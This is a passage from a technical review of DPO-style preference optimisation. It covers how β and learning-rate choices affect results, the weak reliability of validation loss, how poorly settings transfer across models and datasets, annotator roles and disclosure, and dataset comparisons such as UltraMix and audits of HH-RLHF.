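For these 200-token answers, a β of 20 in the averaged loss matches a β of 0.1 in the summed loss. The matching β would be 5 for 50-token answers and 100 for 1,000-token answers. A real dataset contains answers of many lengths, so no single factor converts one β into the other.

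With averaging and 200-token answers, the β values of 5 and 10 correspond to summed values of 0.025 and 0.05, which are lower than Zephyr's 0.1. With summing, they would be 50 and 100 times Zephyr's value, and at β = 5 a pair would count as 90% likely after its gap had widened by only 0.44. The training signal would then fade almost immediately, so values this large suggest averaging. When a paper gives β without the formula, readers have to guess which version it used.

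Learning rates have a similar problem, because their effect depends on the number of updates. With 64,000 pairs, training for three epochs in batches of 32 takes 6,000 updates, while training for one epoch in batches of 128 takes 500. Two papers can therefore report the same learning rate and dataset even though one model received twelve times as many updates.

### How far apart are good and bad settings?

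The most detailed evidence comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with one epoch of DPO on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset released with Olmo 3. They used the standard summed loss and a batch size of 128, which gave about 2,031 updates per run.

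Mahadik and colleagues tested every size on the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings where other values seemed to work better for a size, so that each size had between 10 and 18. They scored every model on eleven benchmarks. An LLM judged the four chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and an Elo rating). The other seven were scored automatically and covered science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following exact instructions.

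An Elo rating, a system best known from chess, turns wins and losses into a single number. A lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

At 4B, the best and worst settings in a grid of 16 differed by about 295 points, so the best model would win about 85% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, a win probability of about 73%. The choice of β and learning rate thus mattered more than whether to use DPO. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. If the 176 points are the gain of the best setting, the worst model was about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about two times in three.

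The size of such a range depends on how widely the researchers search, since a large enough learning rate can ruin a model. But the learning rates tested at 4B ran from 4×10⁻⁷ to 8×10⁻⁶, which includes the values used for Zephyr (5×10⁻⁷) and by Rafailov and colleagues (1×10⁻⁶). The largest β tested was 0.08, so the grid does not show how the common default of 0.1 would have performed.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, also found that DPO was sensitive to β. They trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and scored it on MT-Bench. A β of 0.01 did relatively well, but every other value they tried did substantially worse, and some did worse than the SFT model. Tunstall and colleagues had obtained a clear gain with a β of 0.1, using the same pretrained model and dataset. They used a batch size of 32, whereas Liao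 and colleagues used 128, which may partly explain the difference. Liao and colleagues were also introducing a method that adjusts its own settings, so they had an interest in showing that DPO is hard to tune.

### Can validation loss find the right setting?

The least demanding way to choose a setting is to hold back some preference pairs and pick the model with the lowest DPO loss on them. Mahadik and colleagues held back 1,300 pairs to test this. They measured the result as regret, which is how far the chosen setting falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst. Regret runs from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst.

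Choosing settings by validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the automatically scored ones and 0.53 across all eleven. If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst for chat.

One possible reason is that β appears in the loss, so the losses of runs with different β values are not on the same scale. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked learning rates separately within each β and compared the order with the benchmark results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the loss, the correlation ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest, so removing the effect of β did not make the loss reliable. The share of training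 pairs that a model ranks correctly matched the benchmark order closely at 0.6B and 1.7B, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but poorly from 4B upwards.

Choosing settings by validation loss worked better in an earlier set of runs, in which a search program tried 20 settings per size over a wider range of β. Average regret was 0.21 over all benchmarks and 0.39 for chat. The wider range may explain part of this improvement, because very bad settings stretch the regret scale and make any reasonable choice look good. In their own runs, Liao and colleagues also found that training curves and validation results looked similar across settings while MT-Bench scores varied sharply.

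The best settings also depend on the benchmark. At 8B, the best learning rate was 0.4 millionths for chat and 4 millionths for the automatically scored tests. The settings mostly ranked similarly across the chat benchmarks, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. For the other seven benchmarks, the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27. The agreement among chat benchmarks makes a team's choice of setting depend less on which of them it uses, but it doesn't prove that they measure quality correctly, since they may share the biases of their LLM judges.

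### Do good settings carry over to other models and datasets?

In the shared grid, the settings that suited small models on chat tended to be wrong for larger ones, so tuning a small model to save computing may not find good settings for a large one. Chat rankings of the settings at 0.6B and 1.7B had a correlation of 0.70, and those at 4B, 8B and 14B had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13.

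The best setting for one model did not always work well for another of similar size. On all eleven benchmarks together, the best shared setting at 0.6B was also the best at 1.7B, but the best setting at 1.7B had a regret of 0.997 when applied to the 4B model. The 0.6B model's best setting had a regret of only 0.287 on the 8B model. Results across model families were also mixed. The correlation between setting rankings was 0.67 for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2-1B, but −0.40 for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B.

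Some of these reversals could be chance. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, and a correlation of −0.13 across nine settings is hard to distinguish from zero. The near-maximal regret at 4B is harder to attribute to chance, although a second seed would make it more convincing.

To test the effect of the dataset, they repeated the shared grid with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table gives each dataset's best setting over all eleven benchmarks and the regret from using that setting on the other dataset. Each setting is the learning rate in millionths followed by β.

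| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4; 0.01 | 4; 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4; 0.01 | 4; 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2; 0.01 | 4; 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1; 0.01 | 4; 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1; 0.01 | 4; 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback, so a researcher who reused it there would have had the weakest DPO baseline in the grid.

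The length of training may also be a cause, alongside the content of the pairs. One epoch had about 469 updates on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on Dolci, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move the model. At 8B, the products for the best settings are nearly equal, at 0.002031 on Dolci and 0.001876 on UltraFeedback. This suggests that some of the regret comes from the length of training, though it doesn't explain why the best β also changed. Training for the same number of updates on both datasets would separate the effect of length from that of content.

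The best settings for both datasets may lie outside the shared grid. Every winner on Dolci had the lowest β in the grid, and every winner on UltraFeedback had the highest learning rate. Two datasets are also too few to estimate how often a change of data reverses the ranking.

The β result has a precedent. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites win rates from an earlier DPO variant, β-DPO, for pairs sorted by how much better the preferred answer was. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% when the two answers were close in quality, but raised it from 7% to 31% when they were far apart.

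### Early checkpoints as a cheaper search

If settings have to be chosen anew for each model and dataset, it matters how much training the search requires. Mahadik and colleagues saved models during training and checked how soon the ranking of settings resembled the final one. After 600 updates, about 30% of the run, the correlation with the final ranking on all eleven benchmarks was 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the settings that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end.

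A nine-setting search could therefore stop every run at 30% and finish only the best one, using as much computing as 3.4 full runs instead of nine. A full run of a 14B model took about 165 hours on one H100 GPU, so this would save more than 900 hours, before subtracting the time spent on evaluation.

No single stopping point is safe in every case, however. After 96 updates on UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's chat ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at only 0.08; after 144 updates, the correlation was 0.72. With Llama models, choosing the best setting after 400 updates identified the setting that finished best at 3B and 8B but not at 1B, where the regret was 0.145. Running the best two or three settings to the end would give some protection against such changes.

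### Why SimPO is hard to tune

Comparing DPO with one of its variants raises a further difficulty, because the variant may have more settings to search. SimPO drops the reference policy and adds a required margin γ (gamma). Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer counts as more likely to win only when the gap $a_w - a_l$ exceeds γ/β, so changing β changes the gap that a given γ requires. With γ = 6, the gap must exceed 3 when β is 2, but only 0.6 when β is 10.

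β also determines which pairs influence training, as Fan and colleagues point out. Leaving γ aside, take a pair that the model already ranks correctly, with $a_w - a_l$ = 0.5. Doubling β from 5 to 10 reduces the pair's push on the model from 0.38 to 0.07. For a pair ranked the wrong way round, with a difference of −0.5, the push rises from 4.6 to 9.9. A larger β thus concentrates training on the model's mistakes. This helps if the mistakes are real and does harm if the labels are wrong, so the best value depends on a mix of pairs that nobody knows in advance.

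Fan and colleagues describe β more completely than Liao and colleagues, who say it only rescales the updates and treat γ as the most important setting. In Liao and colleagues' own equation, β also appears inside the logistic function, where it changes the relative weight of different pairs.

Both groups show that DPO has its own margin. For each pair, the DPO loss subtracts β times the difference between the reference policy's log-probabilities for the two answers. SimPO replaces these per-pair margins with a single value, γ, for the whole dataset. A γ that suits pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality can be too large for pairs whose answers are nearly alike.

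Fan and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B. On pairs of similar quality, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs of clearly different quality, the same change lowered it slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%. But they used a β of 2 for the first set and 10 for the second, which made the same γ five times as demanding in the first. The experiment shows that a poor combination of β and γ can ruin a run, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of β.

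### What ξ-DPO proposes

ξ-DPO (ξ is the Greek letter xi) replaces β and γ with one setting that a developer can calculate from the data. For each pair, it divides the difference between the average log-probabilities by the size of their sum:

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Multiplying both averages by any β leaves $m$ unchanged, so β drops out of the formula. Because log-probabilities are never positive, $m$ lies between −1 and 1. If the preferred answer averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.2, $m$ is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

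Training then raises $m$ toward a target ξ, and the loss is the square of the shortfall. With a target of 0.35, the pair in the example falls short by 0.15 and has a loss of 0.0225. Pairs already above the target have almost no influence, because a function called LeakyReLU shrinks negative shortfalls. Without it, training would pull well-separated pairs back together. When Fan and colleagues trained one Llama 3 model without it, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, which is lower than before preference training.

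The developer sets ξ by calculating $m$ for every pair with the untrained model and taking a high percentile of those values. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model chose the pairs, because such a model can distinguish answers of similar quality. They use the 99.9th when a weaker reward model chose the pairs. The resulting targets ranged from 0.28 to 0.9 in their four experiments.

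ξ-DPO beat SimPO in all four experiments, by between 1.9 and 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. It also seemed tolerant of its setting, since moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile cost 1.1 points in one experiment and moving from the 99.9th to the 97th cost 0.8 in another. In both tests, though, the percentile used for the main results was also the best of the three tried, on the same benchmark. The rule may therefore owe something to the scores it is supposed to predict, and an independent test on new datasets would settle this. ξ-DPO also leaves the learning rate to be tuned, which for DPO was one of the two settings behind the 295-point range.

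### Unequal tuning of the baseline and the new method

Researchers who introduce a method usually have a reason to tune it carefully. If their DPO baseline keeps settings from an earlier recipe, the comparison measures the effect of the extra tuning as well as that of the new loss.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose two methods are equally good and each one's possible settings are spread evenly over the 295 Elo points found at 4B. One random setting lands on average in the middle of the range, while the best of nine random settings lands on average 90% of the way up. The method with nine attempts would lead by 118 points and win about 66% of comparisons, despite being no better.

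Further attempts add much less. Three values each of β, γ and the learning rate give 27 settings, compared with nine for DPO. Under the same assumptions, 27 attempts would have an advantage of only 19 points over nine, or a win rate of about 53%. So a modest search of the baseline's settings removes most of the bias, even if the new method gets more attempts.

The calculation probably exaggerates the problem for a sensible default, which should do better than a random choice. But the regret of 1.00 at 8B and 14B shows that a setting chosen carefully on one dataset can do worse than a random one on another. Mahadik and colleagues kept the loss fixed, so their results show how much poor settings can weaken a DPO baseline, but not how often they have weakened published ones.

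### What a tuned baseline requires

A DPO baseline counts as tuned only if researchers have searched at least β and the learning rate together, on the same starting model and dataset as the new method. Citing the settings from Zephyr or Tülu 2 is not enough, because they come from other models and, often, other data. The paper should report the range searched and the number of settings tried for each method, including any pilot runs. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the researchers should extend the search or report that they stopped there.

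Readers also need to know how researchers chose the winning settings. Validation loss alone is weak evidence of tuning. Choosing settings on the benchmark that the paper reports favours whichever method had more attempts, so it is better to choose on one set of prompts and report on another. Publishing the scores for all settings, as Mahadik and colleagues did, lets readers see whether a new method wins at most of them or only at a chosen few.

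DPO settings are hard to interpret without the loss formula, so a paper has to state whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities and whether it includes an SFT term. It also has to report β, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of updates. Releasing the model from before the DPO stage also helps. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists separate downloads for the models after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage, so outsiders can measure what DPO added and try other settings from the same starting point.

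Tuning DPO's settings can be expensive, especially for university groups working with large models. Using early checkpoints lowers the cost, and searching over a few settings is much better than not searching at all. A group that can't afford even that can still publish a useful comparison if it describes the baseline as "DPO with Zephyr's settings, not tuned for this model" and limits its claim to those settings.

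## How do preference data and annotation differ, and what goes unreported?

Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings for one preference dataset could be the worst for another. A dataset's name is little help in predicting such reversals, because the teams that build datasets choose different judges, give them different criteria, collect judgements in different forms, and have different ways of checking judgements and merging conflicting ones. Any of these choices can change which answer in a pair is labelled as preferred.

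### What annotators are supposed to judge

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles for annotators. For example, an annotator deciding whether an answer that quotes an offensive song lyric is harmful could apply the company's policy, estimate what most people would think, or vote as a member of the public on what the model should be allowed to write.

In the first role, "extension", annotators stand in for developers who lack the time to judge every case, so the developers can overrule any judgement they disagree with. In the second, "evidence", annotators know something the developers don't, such as the right dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive, so a developer who disagrees has a reason to reconsider. In the third, "authority", the annotators' decision counts even if the developers think it mistaken, because the annotators represent the public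 as a small legislature would.

Each role calls for a different dataset:

| Role | Whom to select | A fitting question | Is disagreement an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Usually |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
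| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | No |

OpenAI's account of InstructGPT fits the extension model of annotation. The researchers said they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also graded the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

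Anthropic's researchers did nearly the opposite in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and removed only a small number who did very poor work. Coyne classes this approach as evidence, along with a DeepMind project that asked annotators whether answers broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Jury learning, a 2022 method, is an example of authority. It lets a developer specify which groups of annotators decide a case and in what proportions.

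These classifications are interpretations, because developers rarely state the role they have in mind. Coyne finds their reasons "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated", though he doesn't count how often. Some of the papers he surveyed, including those that introduced DPO and its variants IPO and KTO, take the preference data for granted and so would fit any of the three roles.

Parts of a pipeline can also serve conflicting aims. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, an ability that would matter more if the researchers wanted evidence from annotators than if they wanted their own views repeated. Anthropic kept a chat channel for difficult cases, where the researchers' opinions could influence annotators who were supposed to judge for themselves. Coyne considers both conflicts minor and allows that Anthropic may have needed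 the channel. Combining aims can make sense, for example if the developers themselves want to follow the community's standards, but outsiders can't tell whether a combination is deliberate or an oversight unless the developers explain it.

Annotators may not know whether their role is to apply the company's standards or their own. OpenAI instructed its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harm to apply. If one annotator applies company policy and another a personal standard, their labels measure different things, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

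### From judgements to preference pairs

The usual format is a choice between two answers, but OpenAI had contractors rank up to nine. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on learning from human feedback, found that most formats gave annotators no way to reject both answers. This is a particular problem for judgements of harm. If both answers explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, the annotator still has to prefer one, and DPO then trains the model to favour it over the other.

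When annotators rate answers instead of comparing them, someone has to turn the ratings into pairs. Suppose four answers to a prompt receive 9, 8, 5 and 2. Zephyr's rule pairs the 9 with one of the others at random, so the gap in rating may be 1, 4 or 7. Pairing the best with the worst gives a gap of 7, and using every combination gives six pairs. A paper could call any of the three resulting datasets by the name of the original ratings dataset.

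Disagreement creates a further choice. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B, and $d$ the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Training on the share itself uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If three of five annotators prefer A, the best gap is 0.41. Keeping the five votes as five separate pairs leads to the same gap. A majority vote replaces $p = 0.6$ with $p = 1$, and the loss then keeps falling however large the gap becomes. In DPO, $d$ is β times the widening of the log-probability gap. With β at 0.1, the individual votes thus favour a widening of about 4, whereas the majority label sets no limit.

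The difference matters most when the same people are always outvoted. If 60% of annotators prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer tactful ones, majority voting marks the blunt answer as preferred in every pair. Coyne considers a majority label reasonable for extension, where disagreement is noise, but unsuitable for estimating a community's views, where the aim is to measure how opinion is divided. Asking about qualities such as accuracy and tone separately avoids some of this merging. Coyne cites a 14-dataset comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024) as evidence that separate labels work better than a single overall one.

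### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's annotators and 63% for Anthropic's. These figures are second-hand. The first is slightly higher than the 73% in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and both describe agreement among annotators. Lodoen and Orchard also write that OpenAI selected people who agreed with each other, whereas Coyne describes a hiring test with a threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers.

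Screening alone could produce a 13-point gap in agreement, so even exact figures would not show that OpenAI had better annotators. Suppose every annotator independently picks the researchers' preferred answer with probability $q$. Two annotators agree when both pick it or neither does, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. For $q$ = 0.86 they agree on 76% of pairs, and for $q$ = 0.75 on 62.5%. A team that hires for agreement with its researchers will therefore usually report higher agreement among its annotators too. Anthropic's researchers chose not to filter on agreement, hoping that more varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

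The choice of pairs has a similar effect on agreement. Annotators who agree on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones would agree on 75% overall if half the pairs were easy, but on only 63% if a fifth were. Rankings of nine answers include comparisons of the best with the worst, which should be easier than many comparisons of two answers from the same model.

The number of options also changes what a percentage means. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

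$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from random choices. With two options chosen equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. If annotators can also declare a tie and use all three options equally often, $p_e$ is 0.33 and the same 63% gives a kappa of 0.45. Readers can therefore interpret an agreement rate only if they know the screening rule, how the pairs were chosen, how ties were treated and which group the annotators were compared with.

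### What papers disclosed about annotators

Kirk and colleagues examined 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Only nine of the 50 documented their annotators well, for instance with a demographic breakdown. Others gave broad details such as the number of workers or the hiring platform, and most neither described the workforce nor discussed its biases. The InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper were both among the nine, so a comparison of those two pipelines makes annotator reporting in the literature look better than it is.

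The automated search ended in February 2023, before the DPO paper appeared, so the count does not measure current practice. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that their keywords missed some papers, and they relied on their own judgement of what counts as solid documentation. Even so, the count of nine out of 50 would have to be badly wrong for most papers to have solid documentation.

The better-documented papers show why the missing details matter. Most projects employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. In Anthropic's 2022 work, 20 people produced 80% of the feedback, and in OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, five people produced half. A headcount alone would not reveal this concentration. If those five contributed equally, one person's strong preference for long answers could affect about a tenth of the data.

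Kirk and colleagues describe the annotators as overwhelmingly US-based, English-speaking, aged 25 to 34 and educated to master's level. But Lodoen and Orchard describe OpenAI's annotators as mainly Filipino and Bangladeshi, so readers can't infer a project's missing demographics from the general pattern. At least 13 papers also relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing prompts or evaluating models.

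Kirk and colleagues propose attaching a pseudonymous annotator ID to every judgement and publishing a statement of the annotators' backgrounds as far as privacy allows. The IDs would let outsiders check whether a result depends on a few prolific annotators by retraining without their judgements.

### Human labels and labels from a model

Language models supplied many of the preferences in open datasets, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, people write principles, and a model rather than a person judges which answer in each pair follows them better. The principles express the developers' preferences, but the model learned what a word such as "harmful" means from its training text.

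Using AI feedback instead of human feedback may matter little for raising benchmark scores. Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI feedback did about as well as training on human feedback, or better, at much lower cost. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a modest difference in the labels themselves. Human annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. The gap may well differ for newer models.

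Human and model labels also differ in how their errors combine. If three people each match the experts 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote matches 78% of the time. Asking one model three times helps much less if it repeats the same mistake. People share biases too, so extra annotators will help less than in this calculation. Readers can't estimate how much they help if a paper calls both kinds of label "human preferences".

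Using the same term for human and model labels also hides what another team would need to know to repeat the work. Human labels require details of recruitment, instructions and pay, while model labels require the model version and the exact wording of its prompt. If GPT-4 made every choice, the data do not directly support a claim that people prefer one style of answer.

The term "RLHF" can be equally misleading. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe by Amazon researchers that ends with a stage called RLHF. The paper states clearly that this means reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and that the team commissioned no new human labels. Without that explanation, many readers would assume that people had judged the model's answers.

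### Five datasets under the same training

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public datasets with the same code and settings to test how much the dataset matters. TuluDPO (the preference data from Tülu 3) and ORPO (a mixture that shares its name with the DPO variant) cover many tasks. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

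Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models and averaged each one's scores over 14 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics, instruction following and code. The table gives the averages for three of the models. The last row is UltraMix, a dataset they selected from the other five datasets.

| DPO dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 | 46.61 |
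| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 | 50.87 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 | 45.69 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 | 49.55 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 | 46.51 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 | 45.92 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 | 52.04 |

DPO raised Llama's average score by 0.07 to 3.87 points depending on which of the five original datasets was used, so a team could conclude that DPO does nothing or that it clearly helps. Some scores on individual tests changed more than the average. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. The ranking of the datasets also depended on the model. ORPO was slightly better than UltraFeedback for Llama and Qwen, but for SmolLM3 it was nearly four points worse and left the model scoring lower than before DPO.

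Even with identical training settings, this comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because those settings may suit some datasets better than others. The datasets also differ in size. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and ORPO about 40,000, so with equal epochs and batch sizes a model trained on TuluDPO receives nearly seven times as many updates. None of the 14 benchmarks uses a person or an LLM judge to choose the better of two answers, so the results measure how preference data affects other abilities.

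### Re-annotation and UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then used a separate reward model, FsfairX, to score both answers in every pair. The preferred answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful explanation.

The 20–30% figure can't be read as the share of labels that are mistakes, because many pairs contain nearly identical answers, for which either order is defensible, and reward models also make errors. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, so the figure is less likely to be a quirk of FsfairX, but both models could share a bias.

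To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs whose prompts an LLM had rated good or excellent, whose difficulty was above "very easy", and whose preferred answer had the higher reward. They also removed duplicates and low-scoring answers. The resulting 170,000 pairs barely beat TuluDPO on Llama (54.16 against 53.96) and did worse on instruction following and code, so they added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs. They then added 3,000 pairs whose prompts asked for information or reasoning, some of them only average in quality. The final set of 190,000 pairs is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but beats it by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models.

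The gain appears on every model, which is good evidence that selection can make a smaller dataset more useful. The size of the gain is less certain, because Djuhera and colleagues revised the mixture after seeing where it fell short and then tested it on the same benchmarks. The six models they added later make it less likely that the result is specific to Llama or Qwen, but only new benchmarks would show whether the mixture suits these 14 in particular. Their diagnosis of what the first version lacked also relies on inconsistent figures, since they give the share of information-seeking prompts in TuluDPO as 38% in one place and 48.6% in another.

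The filter also changes whose preferences the dataset contains. A HelpSteer pair enters UltraMix only if the reward model ranks its two responses in the order derived from the original ratings.

### When only the prompts change

In online training, a dataset can matter even if no one uses its labels. For the last stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues needed prompts for a model with 106 billion parameters. The model wrote its own answers, and an open reward model scored them. They considered three public preference datasets as sources and scored the answers already in each, with these results after filtering:

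| Source of prompts | Pairs left | Average reward, preferred and rejected | Average length in tokens, preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 and 12.08 | 1,055 and 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 and 2.95 | 439 and 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 and −8.41 | 79 and 73 |

Training on the unfiltered prompts in HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 paper, noticeably harmed other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3 looked promising because it had the largest reward gap between preferred and rejected answers, but during training the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to prompts too complex for the reward model to judge reliably.

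They chose HH-RLHF after removing about a third of the examples, which had missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers. The final run raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and the win rate on its creative-writing part from 38.6% to 53.0%. Other monitored scores moved by at most 1.3 points.

Chang and colleagues give no numbers for the two regressions, so readers can't judge how large they were or whether they exceed the normal variation between runs. The account is still useful, because many papers would mention only the prompt set that worked. It also shows that "trained on HH-RLHF" may mean training on the prompts alone, without the human choices the dataset was built to record.

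### An audit of HH-RLHF

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the human choices in HH-RLHF. They drew up seven categories of values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 items. In a trial on 200 items, the researchers' agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

| Category | Share of items |
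|---|---|
| Seeking information for immediate use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The coders also found harmful answers marked as preferred. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the preferred answer suggested redefining what it means to be a woman. Obi and colleagues report several such cases but no overall rate.

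They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset. When people checked 500 results, they accepted 84% of the classifier's labels. The preferred and rejected answers had almost the same profile: 33.84% of preferred answers and 33.71% of rejected ones were in wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each were in justice and rights.

This near-identity limits what the audit can show about preferences. Reward models and DPO learn from the difference between two answers, and when both answers fall into the same category, the category doesn't show which value the annotator favoured. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each item. The two versions of an HH-RLHF dialogue are typically identical until the last answer, so in longer dialogues the classifier may never have reached the part that differs. The shares are better evidence of what users asked about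 than of what annotators valued. They do show that these pairs give a model few training examples involving justice or rights.

Obi and colleagues applied the same classifier to a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and described each instruction and its answer as a "human preference conversation", although no person had chosen between answers. The name HH-RLHF is also ambiguous. Obi and colleagues' copy had about 169,000 pairs, while Chang and colleagues started from 112,052, presumably a different version or subset.

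An audit can't establish whether annotators' values influence the finished model. Kirk and colleagues link the narrow pool of crowdworkers to political and religious biases in models, but attributing those biases to the pool requires comparing it with a different pool. Obi and colleagues cite a more direct experiment from 2021, in which Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned models on data chosen to reflect particular values. The models became less toxic and followed those values more closely, without losing performance. However, the experiment changed the training examples rather than the people judging them.

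To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers would need to have two groups judge the same pairs under the same instructions, then train the same starting model on each set of labels, with several seeds. Giving one group two versions of the instructions would isolate the effect of the wording in the same way. Coyne lists the effect of instructions on annotators' judgements among the questions that still need empirical work. Researchers could study that effect without training a model.

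## Why can win rates from different papers not be compared?

Preference judgements are used again in the last step of a recipe, when an LLM judge compares the trained model's answers with an opponent's. The win rate depends on the model, but also on the prompts, the opponent, the judge and the scoring rule, all of which may differ between two papers.

### How an evaluation produces a win rate

The judge receives each prompt with both models' answers and some written instructions, and returns a verdict. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of model $m$ against opponent $b$ as the average verdict. For $N$ prompts this is

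$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(z_m^{(i)},\, z_b^{(i)},\, x_i\big)$$

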